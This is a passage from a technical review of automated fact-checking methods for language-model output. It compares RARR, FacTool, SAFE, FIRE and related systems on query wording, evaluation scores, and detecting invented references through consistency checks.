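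The nasal-cycle correction is probably wrong. The 2016 study is evidently *Measuring and Characterizing the Human Nasal Cycle* (Kahana-Zweig, Geva-Sagiv and colleagues), which recorded the airflow of 33 people over 24 hours. Their dominant nostril changed about every 2 hours when awake and about every 4.5 hours when asleep. The passage was about sleep, but the query left out "when you sleep". The search returned a figure that fits waking hours, and the edit applied it to sleep. A better query would have been "How often do your nostrils switch during sleep?" An open query should omit the disputed detail but keep every condition the claim depends on.

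The prompt for the agreement model has a similar flaw. In one of its examples, the passage dates the roots of social work to the 1800s and the evidence dates them to the 1880s. The example treats this as a disagreement, although "the 1800s" usually means the whole century, which includes the 1880s. Such an example could teach a model to flag true claims.

The query prompt steers PaLM towards open questions, which make up 12 of the prompt's 13 sample queries. Gao and colleagues inspected the queries for 40 passages and found that more than 80% of the passages had questions covering every aspect of the text, so up to seven may have had a gap. Covering a detail is easier than testing it, and Gao and colleagues report no separate figure for testing.

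### Passages, sentences and questions as queries

To find out whether writing questions was worth the effort, Gao and colleagues compared it with two simpler methods. One used the whole passage as a single search query, and the other used each sentence as a query. They tested all three on 150 passages from each of three sources:

- PaLM's answers to factual questions from a dataset called Natural Questions
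- PaLM's reasoning about yes/no questions from StrategyQA, which require several steps
- replies by LaMDA, a Google dialogue model, in conversations from QReCC

To compute the attribution score, a model estimates how likely each piece of evidence is to support each sentence. The score is the average of the highest estimate for each sentence. Preservation is 100% minus the number of character edits as a percentage of the original length. Without this second measure, a system could score perfectly by replacing the passage with a copy of a web page. The combined score merges attribution and preservation the way F1 merges precision and recall.

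| Passages | Search query | Attribution before edits | Attribution after edits | Preservation | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Whole passage | 45.4 | 47.2 | 98.4 | 63.8 |
| | Each sentence | 49.1 | 52.1 | 97.0 | 67.8 |
| | Generated questions | 45.6 | 54.9 | 89.6 | 68.1 |
| StrategyQA | Whole passage | 39.4 | 30.3 | 98.8 | 46.4 |
| | Each sentence | 43.7 | 44.3 | 98.8 | 61.2 |
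| | Generated questions | 37.6 | 45.1 | 89.9 | 60.0 |
| QReCC | Whole passage | 19.7 | 20.6 | 96.3 | 34.0 |
| | Each sentence | 19.0 | 19.6 | 97.0 | 32.6 |
| | Generated questions | 18.8 | 29.4 | 80.2 | 43.1 |

Searching with the whole passage works poorly because one query has to find evidence for several claims at once. Oddly, attribution on StrategyQA fell by 9 points with this method, although the edits changed barely 1% of the text.

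Questions and sentences score much closer to each other. Questions lead by 0.3 points on Natural Questions, and sentences lead by 1.2 on StrategyQA. When Gao and colleagues ran RARR three times on the Natural Questions passages, the combined score had a standard deviation of 1.0. If the sentence method varies as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.4, so neither lead is good evidence that one method is better.

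On QReCC, the questions lead by 10.5 points, far more than chance would explain. But replies in a conversation are full of pronouns, and a sentence such as "It was named after him" is useless as a search query on its own. The query generator has the earlier conversation as input, so it can replace the pronouns with names. Much of the gain may come from supplying those names rather than from asking a question.

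The combined score also favors methods that change little, because every unchanged character raises the preservation score, even in a false statement. RARR changed about 10% of the text on Natural Questions and StrategyQA when it searched with generated questions, compared with 3% and 1% when it searched with the draft's own sentences. On StrategyQA, a system that searched with those sentences and then made no edits would have a combined score of 60.8, higher than the full RARR system's 60.0.

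Another problem is that the attribution score depends on which queries found the evidence. Before editing, the same StrategyQA drafts score 43.7 with evidence found by using their own sentences as queries and 37.6 with evidence found by questions. Sentence queries evidently find pages that agree with the draft more often. Some of those pages will be good evidence for true claims and others will repeat the draft's mistakes, but the score counts both as support. It also counts a sentence as supported if any source in the report backs it, even when another source contradicts it.

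Gao and colleagues came closer to measuring truth when they had PaLM extract a short answer from each Natural Questions passage. RARR's edits improved the accuracy of those answers by roughly 5%, but accuracy fell slightly on StrategyQA. Without the same test for sentence queries, we can't tell which kind of query removed more errors.

Excluding Wikipedia from the search results separated the two methods more clearly. On Natural Questions, the combined score dropped from 68.1 to 64.3 with questions and from 67.8 to 60.3 with sentences. That 4-point gap is nearly three times the typical chance difference between two runs. On StrategyQA, questions also moved ahead, but only slightly, 57.6 to 56.7. PaLM's answers often resemble Wikipedia articles, so searching with one of its sentences tends to find similar text there. Without Wikipedia, fewer pages share the draft's wording, so a question that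 doesn't depend on that wording does better.

Query writing also benefits from a strong model on harder material. When a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM wrote the queries and the large version did the rest, the combined score fell by 0.7 points on Natural Questions. On StrategyQA it fell by about 4 points, as calculated from the published attribution and preservation figures. When the smaller model also did the editing, the total loss on StrategyQA was about 6 points, so most of the loss came from the queries.

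### Searching with the claim's own words

*Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a later system that takes the opposite approach to RARR. FIDES splits an answer into short factual statements, replaces pronouns with names, and uses each statement as a search query. On GPT-3.5's answers to Natural Questions, it scored 0.714, compared with 0.534 for the paper's own run of RARR. The score combines how much of the answer the evidence supports with how much of the retrieved evidence is useful.

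Yan and colleagues argue that generated questions are often irrelevant or miss facts. Their example is a draft that calls Mount Rainier one of the world's most dangerous volcanoes because many people live nearby. One generated question is "How tall is Mount Rainier?", which has nothing to do with that claim. The criticism is fair, but their suggested replacement, "Why is Mount Rainier the most dangerous active volcano in the world?", presupposes the claim and exaggerates it. It may work well for finding supporting pages, but "Which volcanoes do experts consider the most dangerous?" would be a better test.

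Most of FIDES's advantage over RARR existed before it corrected anything. The unedited answers scored 0.665 for support when checked against FIDES's evidence and 0.508 against RARR's. Editing raised the scores to 0.681 and 0.556. As in RARR's own comparison, searching with the draft's words makes the same draft look better supported, and the score doesn't measure how many of the supported statements are true.

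Sentence queries can still catch errors. In another of Yan and colleagues' examples, the draft places Mount Rainier in Oregon, and the search finds a page that correctly places it in Washington State. Few web pages are likely to make the same mistake, so the closest match has the right answer. Sentence queries are riskier when the mistake is common. If many pages repeat a myth, searching for it will find one, and the likelihood ratio of a match is close to 1. Language models learn largely from web text, so web pages probably match their settled false beliefs more often than their random slips.

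The way search systems rank passages could make this worse. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested dense retrievers, which convert queries and passages into lists of numbers and rank passages by how similar the numbers are. The retrievers ranked passages higher when they matched the query's exact wording, repeated the name in it, or had the relevant sentence at the start. In the hardest test, one passage repeated the name without answering the question, while the other had the answer in the middle of unrelated text. Even the best retrievers ranked the passage with the answer higher less than 10% of the time. The queries were questions, so the study did not measure how often searching for a false sentence returns a page that repeats it. But a query that contains the whole claim gives a retriever more of the draft's wording to match, including the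 error.

Finding different pages doesn't always change the verdict. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025), slanted prompts changed about half of the retrieved documents but shifted the final verdicts by no more than 4%. Copying is also the right choice when the exact words need checking, as when FacTool, a later system, searches for the title of a cited paper. Pasting a news story's headline into a search engine to check the story is riskier.

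### The peach example

Gao and colleagues illustrate the risk of confirmation bias with this sentence from a draft: "Georgia is called the Peach State, but California actually produces the most peaches." When they used the sentence as the query, the search found an article that also put California first. Searching with RARR's generated question, "Which state produces the most peaches?", found a newer article in which South Carolina had replaced California as the top producer. RARR edited the passage to match, which lowered its preservation score and therefore its combined score.

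Figures from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) indicate that the draft in this example was right, although the example seems to show a neutral question catching an error that a sentence query would have confirmed. The figures for 2022, the year of the RARR paper, are from USDA Economic Research Service's *California continues to lead U.S. peach harvest*, and those for later years are from USDA National Agricultural Statistics Service's *Noncitrus Fruits and Nuts 2025 Summary* (2026).

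| Peach production, in tons | California | South Carolina | Georgia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 475,000 | 67,400 | 24,800 |
| 2023 | 480,000 | 38,800 | 4,930 |
| 2024 | 517,000 | 89,300 | 35,800 |
| 2025 | 532,000 | 78,500 | 35,700 |

California grew about seven times as many peaches as South Carolina in 2022, and the USDA Economic Research Service calls the state the long-time leading producer. California also supplied 62% of the country's fresh-market peaches in 2025, according to Weber, Wakefield and Wechsler (2026) in *Fruit and Tree Nuts Outlook*.

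The sentence query therefore found a correct page, while the neutral question led RARR to replace a true claim with a false one. Gao and colleagues do not identify the article about South Carolina. It may have compared only southern states, as RFD News' *Move Over, Georgia* does when it calls South Carolina the leading peach state in the South. A four-sentence window could easily leave out that qualification, but this is only a guess.

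The sentence query was still a weak test. If South Carolina had overtaken California, older articles with California in first place would still be online, and the same search would probably have found one. The match was correct, but it was little evidence for the claim. The open question was a better test because it could return a different state, but in this case it flagged a true claim.

The combined score doesn't distinguish correct edits from incorrect ones. RARR's edit was wrong, so the score was right to fall. But if South Carolina had been the top producer, the same edit would have been correct and the score would have fallen by the same amount. A system tuned to raise this score would learn to search for pages that agree with the draft.

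A neutral query can also return a page that confirms a false belief. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, tested eight dense retrievers with questions that did not mention an answer. For each question, they compared two sentences that differed only in whether they contained the standard answer or an alternative. The more strongly the retriever's underlying language model favored the standard answer, the more the retriever tended to favor the sentence containing it, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.52. The correlations were weaker (0.13 to 0.30) when the sentence with the standard answer described a different relationship and only the other sentence addressed the question.

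Avigad and colleagues used short, artificial sentences and selected cases in which the model already preferred the standard answer. They did not test Google Search or RARR's relevance model. But if a retriever has learned the same error as the model that wrote the draft, leaving the detail out of the query won't fully protect the check from that error.

The remedy for a wrong page is usually better evidence, since the peach question was already worded neutrally. RARR lets users restrict the search to sources they trust, such as official statistics for a claim about harvests. Keeping more than one page per query would also help. Retrieving both peach articles would have shown that the sources disagreed, and the system could then have looked up the production figures before changing the text.

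## FacTool and SAFE: queries fitted to the tool and to earlier results

RARR sends every query to a web search engine, which is poorly suited to checking arithmetic such as long division. *FACTOOL* (Chern, Chern and colleagues, 2023) instead chooses a tool that suits the claim and writes queries for that tool. ChatGPT extracts the claims from a draft, and then either ChatGPT or GPT-4 turns each one into queries.

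| Claim | What FacTool sends | Answerer | When FacTool accepts the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact about the world | Two search queries | Google Search | A model judges it true after reading the search results |
| A calculation | Code that compares the calculation with the stated answer | Python | The code prints "True" |
| A piece of code | Three test inputs and three rival solutions | Python | Its output matches the majority on every input |
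| A citation | The paper's title | Google Scholar | Title and year match, and the paper's authors include the cited ones |

### Search queries for facts about the world

FacTool prompts a model to write two "effective and skeptical" search queries per claim, and the prompt includes examples. For the false claim that Bill Gates is the CEO of Twitter, the queries are "Who is the CEO of twitter?" and "CEO Twitter". For the claim that Michael Phelps is the most decorated Olympian of all time, they are "Who is the most decorated Olympian of all time?" and "Michael Phelps".

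Each pair starts with an open question, so the search can return someone other than the person named in the claim. "CEO Twitter" is the same question in keywords. "Michael Phelps" is a weaker test because, although a page about Phelps would probably mention the record if he held it, a search for his name is unlikely to turn up another athlete with more medals.

GPT-4 sometimes included the disputed detail in its queries. To check the claim that a digital artwork called *Everydays* sold for $69 million, it wrote one query about the sale price and another that included "$69 million". The search results gave both $69.3 million and $69 million, and FacTool rejected the claim. This counts as a success because Chern and colleagues had labeled the claim false, though most readers would accept $69 million as a rounded figure.

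Keeping several results can matter as much as neutral wording. One of FacTool's queries for the false claim that Argentina had not won the World Cup since 1986 was "Last time Argentina won World Cup". Two of the results dated from before Argentina's 2022 win and supported the claim, but others listed that win, and FacTool correctly rejected the claim. RARR keeps only one passage per query, so it could have kept an outdated page that supported the false claim.

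A model can reach the wrong verdict even when its search finds the right evidence. To check the false claim that Jupiter is less dense than Saturn, GPT-4 asked which of the two is less dense. The search returned densities of 1.33 grams per cubic centimeter for Jupiter and 0.687 for Saturn, but GPT-4 still accepted the claim.

### Closed questions for a calculator

FacTool turns "30 / 3 = 10" into the Python command `print(round(30/3, 7) == 10)`. This is a closed question, but including the claimed answer doesn't bias the result, because Python computes 30/3 the same way whatever number is on the other side.

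The model that writes the code can still make mistakes. One draft gave 60,444,034 / 12 as 5,037,002.83, which is correct to two decimal places, but Python printed "False" because GPT-4's code allowed a difference of less than one billionth. For a sum of money in another draft, GPT-4 allowed a difference of up to one cent, which would have been enough to pass this answer too. The difference the code allows has to match how precise the claim is meant to be.

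A more serious mistake is to write a check that can't fail. In another draft, one step stated that 2x + 16,094,295 equals the total cost, without giving the value of x or the total. GPT-4 set x to 5, calculated a total of 16,094,305 and put both numbers in the code, and Python printed "True". It would have printed "True" for any value of x, because GPT-4 calculated the total from x using the same equation, so the check didn't test the draft.

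The same draft also contains an error that arithmetic checks miss. The problem was to find the price of 5,364,765 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of that price. The draft charged full price for all of them and got $26,823,825 instead of $21,459,061. FacTool accepted the calculation because the multiplication was correct. Catching the error required another question about whether this was the right calculation for the problem.

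### Searching for a paper by its title

A title search repeats the draft's words, as RARR's sentence queries did, but here those words are a good test. Google Scholar will probably list the paper under that title if it exists, and an exact match is unlikely if the model invented it. The test would become weaker if invented references appeared in published papers and Google Scholar then indexed those references.

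FacTool's query includes only the title, so it works as an open question about the authors and year, which the search result has to supply. One draft credited "The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Employment" to Acemoglu and Restrepo and dated it 2019. FacTool found the title but rejected the citation because the authors and year were wrong.

Exact matching also rejects some real papers. FacTool flagged a genuine article on MDMA-assisted psychotherapy because the two versions of its long title did not match. Chern and colleagues suggest that abbreviations cause such errors. A reader checking a bibliography can resolve such a false alarm in a minute, but an invented reference that passes may end up in print.

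### Test inputs that miss the bug

To check code, FacTool has a model write three test inputs for the function and three new solutions to the same problem. It runs all the solutions on each input and treats the most common output as correct. The test inputs serve as verification questions, and the new solutions' outputs serve as answers.

One problem asks for a function that counts the vowels in a word, with "y" counting only at the end. The draft did not count capital vowels. The three test inputs, "encyclopedia", "rhythm" and "beautiful", were all in lower case, so the draft gave the expected output each time and FacTool accepted it. All three rival solutions counted capital vowels, so on the input "APPLE" they would have returned 2 and the draft 0. None of the test words ends in "y", so the rule for a final "y" also went untested.

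Another problem asks for a number in binary with "db" on each side, so that 0 becomes "db0db". This time the test inputs included 0, which the draft got wrong by returning "dbdb". But the three solutions FacTool compared it with also returned "dbdb", so FacTool accepted the draft. Unlike the vowel check, which needed a better test input, this check needed more reliable solutions to compare the draft with.

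A majority vote helps only if most of the rival solutions are right. In a third problem, the task was to count how often the digit 7 appears in certain numbers, but the draft counted how many of those numbers contain a 7. When ChatGPT wrote the rival solutions, two of the three had the same mistake, so the vote went against the correct one. GPT-4's solutions were all correct, and comparing the draft with them revealed the error.

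### FacTool compared with self-checking

Chern and colleagues compared FacTool with self-checking, in which the same model looks for errors in a claim without tools. Their main measure is the F1 score for recognizing true claims. The table shows results for GPT-4, with three worked examples in the self-check prompt. The counts in the last two columns follow from the published precision and recall.

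| Claims | F1, self-check → FacTool | False claims accepted | True claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge (56 false, 177 true) | 86.61 → 89.09 | 22 → 11 | 25 → 26 |
| Code (53 false, 111 true) | 85.26 → 92.11 | 33 → 12 | 4 → 6 |
| Arithmetic (38 false, 246 true) | 95.77 → 98.97 | 13 → 0 | 8 → 5 |
| Citations (153 false, 33 true) | 36.71 → 95.24 | 96 → 0 | 4 → 3 |

The dataset description lists 55 faulty programs rather than the 53 inferred from the scores, but this barely changes the comparison. The largest improvement is on citations, where GPT-4 on its own accepted 96 false ones and FacTool accepted none.

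On world knowledge, F1 rose by only 2.5 points, but FacTool accepted half as many false claims and rejected almost the same number of true ones. The likelihood ratio of an acceptance (the acceptance rate for true claims divided by the rate for false ones) rose from 2.2 to 4.3. F1 understates the improvement because it does not directly count correctly rejected false claims.

The same weakness largely explains the case in which self-checking scored higher than FacTool. With ChatGPT instead of GPT-4, self-checking without worked examples had an F1 of 84.88 on world knowledge, compared with 81.25 for FacTool. But self-checking accepted 40 of the 56 false claims, while FacTool accepted 13. A program that accepted every claim would have an F1 of 86.3, higher than either method.

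FacTool with ChatGPT rejected 47 true claims, compared with 17 for self-checking. Chern and colleagues attribute this mainly to poor reasoning about the evidence. In one case, ChatGPT found pages confirming that Sonia Sotomayor is a female Supreme Court justice, then rejected that claim for not mentioning that she was the first Latina on the court.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of query wording. FacTool has evidence that self-checking lacks, and replacing ChatGPT with GPT-4 changes both the model that writes the queries and the one that judges the evidence. A proper test would keep the search engine and the judge the same and change only the queries, for example by using the claim itself as the query.

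*Recon, Answer, Verify* (Shukla, Dutta and Bhattacharyya, 2025) comes closer to such a test. Its system answers questions about a claim from a fixed text, so the evidence stays the same when the questions change. The paper compares true/false questions alone with a mix of true/false and open questions, using two models, four datasets and two ways of generating the questions. The mix did better in 14 of the 16 comparisons, and by about 2 points on average across all 16. This modestly supports including open questions, but the system answered them from a supplied text, so the result may not carry over to search engines.

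### SAFE: five searches in a row

FacTool writes both of its search queries before seeing any results, whereas SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) writes each query after reading the results of earlier ones. Wei, Yang and colleagues introduced SAFE in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024) as a way to score long answers. It used GPT-3.5 Turbo, according to *HalluLens* (2025), a paper that presents a separate benchmark.

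1. The model splits the answer into single facts.
2. It rewrites each fact so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "the film" with the title.
3. It drops facts that are irrelevant to the request.
4. It writes a Google query, reads short extracts from the top three results and writes the next query, for five searches in total.
5. It judges whether all the results together support the fact.

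In principle, this lets the model follow up on what it finds. If the first search for Ilse Brandt's medal returned only a list of winners since 1990, the model could search for earlier winners next.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, compared SAFE with human raters on 786 facts from 18 biographies. They also tested FActScore and their own method, BAFE, which checks each fact against a Wikipedia page and runs a single Google search only if the page does not support the fact.

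| Method | Agreement with the majority of raters | Cost per text | Minutes per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 |

The time given for SAFE assumes that its checks run one after another. The agreement rates also depend on the three raters, who were unanimous on only 685 of the 786 facts.

BAFE did better than SAFE with at most one search per fact, but it also differed in other ways. BAFE could use whole Wikipedia pages, and its search step read five results with their titles, whereas SAFE read three without titles. Any of these differences could explain the gap, so the result doesn't prove that four of SAFE's five searches were useless.

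Two of the cases Zhao and colleagues describe are more revealing. In one, SAFE checked the true fact that the film *City of God* received four Academy Award nominations. Its first, second and fifth searches all returned the same line from a film database, "75 wins & 50 nominations", followed by the heading "Academy Awards, USA". The 50 nominations cover awards of every kind, but SAFE counted them all as Academy Award nominations and rejected the fact. The repeated results added no evidence because they contained the same line.

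In the other case, SAFE had to check whether the Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays. Google notes which words from a query are missing from a result, and these notes show roughly what SAFE searched for. The missing words were "career plays performances" in the first search and "theater plays career" in the second. The second query reworded the first, and both returned many of the same extracts. Gasalla's Wikipedia page describes his stage career over several paragraphs, but SAFE read only short extracts and marked the fact as unsupported.

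### FIRE: deciding whether to search again

SAFE runs five searches even for a claim that one search would settle. *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024) leaves the stopping point to the model. At each step, the model takes the claim and any evidence found so far, and outputs either a verdict or one more Google query. It starts with no evidence, so it can give a verdict without searching. If it reaches a fixed limit on searches, it must give a verdict based on the evidence it has.

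Xie and colleagues ran FIRE, SAFE and FacTool on 559 claims from three datasets. The accuracy figures below are for the 233 world-knowledge claims from FacTool's dataset, and the costs are for all 559.

| Model and system | False claims caught | True claims rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, FacTool | 66% | 19% | $28.43 |
| GPT-4o, SAFE | 77% | 12% | $9.27 |
| GPT-4o, FIRE | 71% | 12% | $3.95 |
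| GPT-4o, FIRE without search | 54% | 13% | $1.70 |
| GPT-4o-mini, FacTool | 82% | 32% | $5.16 |
| GPT-4o-mini, SAFE | 79% | 18% | $3.36 |
| GPT-4o-mini, FIRE | 59% | 12% | $0.34 |
| GPT-4o-mini, FIRE without search | 48% | 16% | $0.11 |

With GPT-4o-mini, FIRE cost a tenth as much as SAFE. At the stated price of about a tenth of a cent per search, FIRE made roughly one search for every three claims, while SAFE made five per claim. Most of the saving came from skipping searches when the model was confident enough to answer from memory.

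Relying on the model's confidence is also a weakness, because FIRE tends to skip the search when the checker confidently accepts the draft's false claim. With GPT-4o-mini, FIRE caught 59% of the false claims in this dataset and SAFE caught 79%, a difference of about 11 claims out of 56. On the other two datasets, the two systems caught similar shares of false claims, and searching helped little. Xie and colleagues suspect that those datasets mostly cover common knowledge.

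Their review of 135 wrong verdicts supports the same conclusion. They traced 16 to false facts in the model's memory and 30 to missing or inaccurate evidence. Many of the others came from unclear claims or wrong labels in the datasets.

Xie and colleagues tested whether requiring searches before every verdict would help, by telling GPT-4o-mini to search at least once or at least twice per claim on another dataset of 631 claims. Search costs nearly doubled, but the F1 score for detecting false claims stayed at 0.67 with one required search and fell to 0.64 with two. The model can't have followed the second instruction consistently, because the amount spent would pay for only about 1.3 searches per claim. The experiment therefore shows little about the effect of searching twice for every claim.

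### Whether later queries fill gaps

FIRE prompts the model to use each new query to find information that isn't in the evidence yet. In early trials, Xie and colleagues found that models often repeated their queries anyway. Adding an instruction to vary their queries did not improve the results. Stopping after two very similar queries or sets of results cut search costs by a third without lowering accuracy.

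Search agents in general seem to find less new material as they go on. *ITER* (2026) analyzed 26,482 runs of an agent that searches the web for research tasks. On a similarity scale where identical queries score 1, consecutive queries averaged 0.66, compared with 0.24 for random pairs from different runs. Some similarity is natural because consecutive queries are on the same subject. But the average number of new pages in the top ten results also fell, from 10 in the first search to 7.6 in the second, 6.6 in the third, and 3.9 from the eighth onward.

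A new page is useful only if it changes what the checker knows. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested a system like FIRE in which the model could request a second round of retrieval. The model requested one for about a quarter of the claims in one dataset and almost a third in another. Correct verdicts rose from 24 to 30 out of 63 on general claims and fell from 33 to 31 out of 55 on climate claims. The second round returned eight passages instead of three, so the improvement may have come from reading more text.

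The most careful comparison is *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* by Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026). They checked 293 claims with a single search, using the claim as the query, and compared this with several ways of continuing the search. In one, the model read the evidence and asked for whatever was missing. In another, it planned up to three questions in advance and followed up on those still open. They also tested an agent that chose its own searches. The same small model (9 billion parameters) judged the evidence each time.

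They first used small collections of passages that human annotators had selected. The single search found complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any, so later queries could add almost nothing. Of the agent's 193 runs on claims based on Wikipedia, 99 ended because it repeated an earlier action. This repetition is a less serious fault than it seems, because there was so little left to find.

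The harder test used all of Wikipedia and large archives of web pages. Accuracy with a single search fell by 17 to 29 points, leaving plenty of room for follow-up queries to help. These queries changed what the judge read, but no method made up the loss. In a later run, asking for missing facts raised accuracy by one to four points. With about 100 claims per dataset, the study was too small to rule out moderate gains, but a large benefit from continued searching is unlikely for this model.

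Later queries are essential when a checker needs one fact to search for the next. Pavlíček and colleagues use the invented claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. One page names the founder as Mira, another gives Mira's birthplace as Alder, and a third places Alder in France. The checker has to find the first two pages before writing the query about Alder.

Shukla and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared writing questions one at a time with writing them all at once. Writing them one at a time scored 3 to 4 points higher with both models on FEVEROUS and HoVer, two datasets of claims that often combine several facts. On political claims from LIAR-RAW, it scored 3 points lower with one model and 11 lower with the other. Part of that loss may be because the all-at-once version took a majority vote over three sets of questions.

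Chains of queries also give a system more chances to fail. Pavlíček and colleagues built a version that had to confirm each link in the chain before writing the next query. In the small collections, it was 14 to 23 points less accurate than a single search, partly because it did not finish on 58 of the 293 claims.

Some newer systems are designed to vary their queries. *PASS-FC* (2025) writes a narrow query and a broad one for each claim, using search operators such as quotation marks and site restrictions. If the verdict looks wrong, it can reread the same evidence instead of searching again. *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) has the model review its previous queries and the gaps in its evidence before it writes another query.

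Putta and colleagues did not test the wording of those queries, but they turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning in one part of the system at a time. On 100 claims, accuracy fell from 75% to 71% when the model wrote the first round of queries without reasoning, to 72% when it reviewed the gaps without it, to 66% when it summarized the evidence without it, and to 65% when it gave the verdict without it. Reading the evidence well may matter more than planning the search, though a difference of a few claims could be chance.

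When a question goes unanswered, the follow-up should ask for different information, as one failure reported by Shukla and colleagues shows. The claim was that BurNIng, a professional gamer, won 19 awards in 2010–2011. The system asked whether he had won 19 awards in those years, and the answerer replied that the text did not say. The system then asked how many he had won and got the same reply, because this question needed the same missing total. It finally judged the claim false. But according to the text, his team won 10 championships in 2010 and he won 9 in 2011. Asking about each year separately would have given the two numbers, which add up to 19.

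## Invented references and biographies: asking for details instead of confirmation

FacTool checks a reference by looking up its title in Google Scholar. Without an outside source, you can question the model that wrote the claim several times and check whether its answers agree. The model should give the same details each time if it has learned the fact, but its details should vary if it is making them up. Three methods from 2023 and 2024 rely on this idea. Their scores come from old models, but researchers tested the idea on newer ones in 2025 and 2026.

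### Who wrote this paper?

Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, asked six models for five existing references on each of 200 computer science topics, or 1,000 titles per model. They searched Bing for each title in quotation marks and counted it as invented if nothing came up. Four computer scientists who checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand each agreed with the Bing results on at least 99. By the Bing test, GPT-4 had invented 47% of its titles, ChatGPT 60% and Llama 2 70B 66%.

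They then asked each model two kinds of questions about its own titles:

- **Direct questions** ask whether the reference exists. There were three versions: a plain question, one which mentioned that a language model had produced the reference, and one which also showed other references for comparison. The model answered each version 10 times, and the score is the share of "yes" replies.
- **The indirect question** begins "Who were the authors of the reference" and requests only a list of names. The model answered it three times in separate sessions, then compared the lists in pairs and estimated the overlap from 0 to 100%. The score is the average overlap, and a reply without a list of names counts as 0.

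One of the titles, "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey", was credited to Mark Braverman and three others in one session and to Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai in another. The two lists had no names in common, which suggests that the title was invented.

The question "Who wrote this?" assumes the paper exists, but asking it repeatedly still tests the reference, because the lists of names can be compared. Two made-up lists will rarely match, whereas two "yes" replies easily match. Agrawal and colleagues took the idea from investigative interviews, where detectives question witnesses separately and ask what a suspect was holding rather than whether it was a gun.

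They measured success with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen real title scores higher than a randomly chosen invented one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect check gives 1. The indirect question did better than any direct one for ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B. For GPT-4, the indirect question (0.878) and the plain direct one (0.887) did about equally well. Neither kind worked well on the three weakest models.

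Averaging the two kinds of scores gave the best AUROC for every model, probably because they fail on different titles. Direct questions tend to miss inventions that sound plausible, such as a survey of a well-known topic. The indirect question tends to flag real works whose authors the model can't recall. The paper's appendix lists indirect scores for a random sample of titles, which show how often each mistake happens:

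| Model | Real titles scoring at least 0.5 | Invented titles scoring at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 21 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| ChatGPT | 17 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

With GPT-4, a score of at least 0.5 is about 7 times as likely for a real title as for an invented one, close to the likelihood ratio of 8 for the open question about Ilse Brandt. But the check would also discard 9 of the 30 real titles.

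Some invented titles get consistent answers about who wrote them because they resemble a famous title. GPT-4 invented *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, and in all three sessions it named Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. Agrawal and colleagues suggest also asking for the year or venue, although a real paper can have several of each. The model might give a consistent year here too, since it could take that from the real book.

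### References from newer models

Newer models still invent references when they can't search. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) asked GPT-5.5 for 20 references related to each of 1,000 papers. They found matching database records for 78.3% of the references at the low reasoning setting and 84.8% at the high one. Some of the unmatched references may also exist. The model's reasoning summaries contained more mentions of checking references at the high setting, but within each setting, references were not consistently more likely to be real when the summary contained more of these mentions.

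Results in medicine are worse. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), the five models released in 2026 made up the reference in 35.3% of responses and got every bibliographic field right in only 31.8%. Models often named a real paper but got its authors wrong. The indirect question is therefore a weaker test of whether a paper exists, because a model may list different authors each time even when the paper is real.

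*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) measured agreement without verification questions, by giving models the same request three times. References that a model produced only once matched a real publication 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those it produced at least twice. The match rate also rose with agreement between models, from 16.5% for titles produced by one model to 87.4% for two and 95.6% for three or more. Part of this pattern may reflect fame, since well-known papers are likely to recur, while an obscure but real paper may appear only once.

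Author names can help expose an invented reference even when a database is available. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a tool that looks up references in Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine. The tool flagged 94 of 100 invented citations that had passed peer review at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference. The citations usually had plausible titles, but their authors did not match any real paper. The test included no genuine citations, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

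### Questions rebuilt from a biography

A biography contains many claims, and regenerating a sentence may produce one about something else. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore worked backwards from each claim to questions it could answer. They wanted to detect confabulations, their term for false statements that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next.

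1. A model splits the biography into claims.
2. For each claim, a model writes six questions to which the claim could be the answer. The prompt rules out yes/no questions and specific facts from the claim.
3. The model that wrote the biography answers each question three times, in as few words as possible.
4. Another model groups the three answers and the original claim by meaning. Two statements belong together if at least one implies the other and neither contradicts the other.
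5. The entropy of the groups is calculated for each question and averaged over the six questions.

Entropy measures how widely the answers are spread. If p is the share of answers in a group, then

semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

where the sum runs over all the groups. The table shows the result for one question, "In what year did Ilse Brandt win the Lindqvist Medal?", when the draft says 1987.

| Three new answers | Group shares, including the draft | Semantic entropy |
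|---|---|---|
| 1987, 1987, 1987 | 1 | 0 |
| 1987, 1987, 1991 | ¾ and ¼ | 0.56 |
| 1991, 1991, 1991 | ¼ and ¾ | 0.56 |
| 1979, 1984, 1991 | ¼, ¼, ¼ and ¼ | 1.39 |

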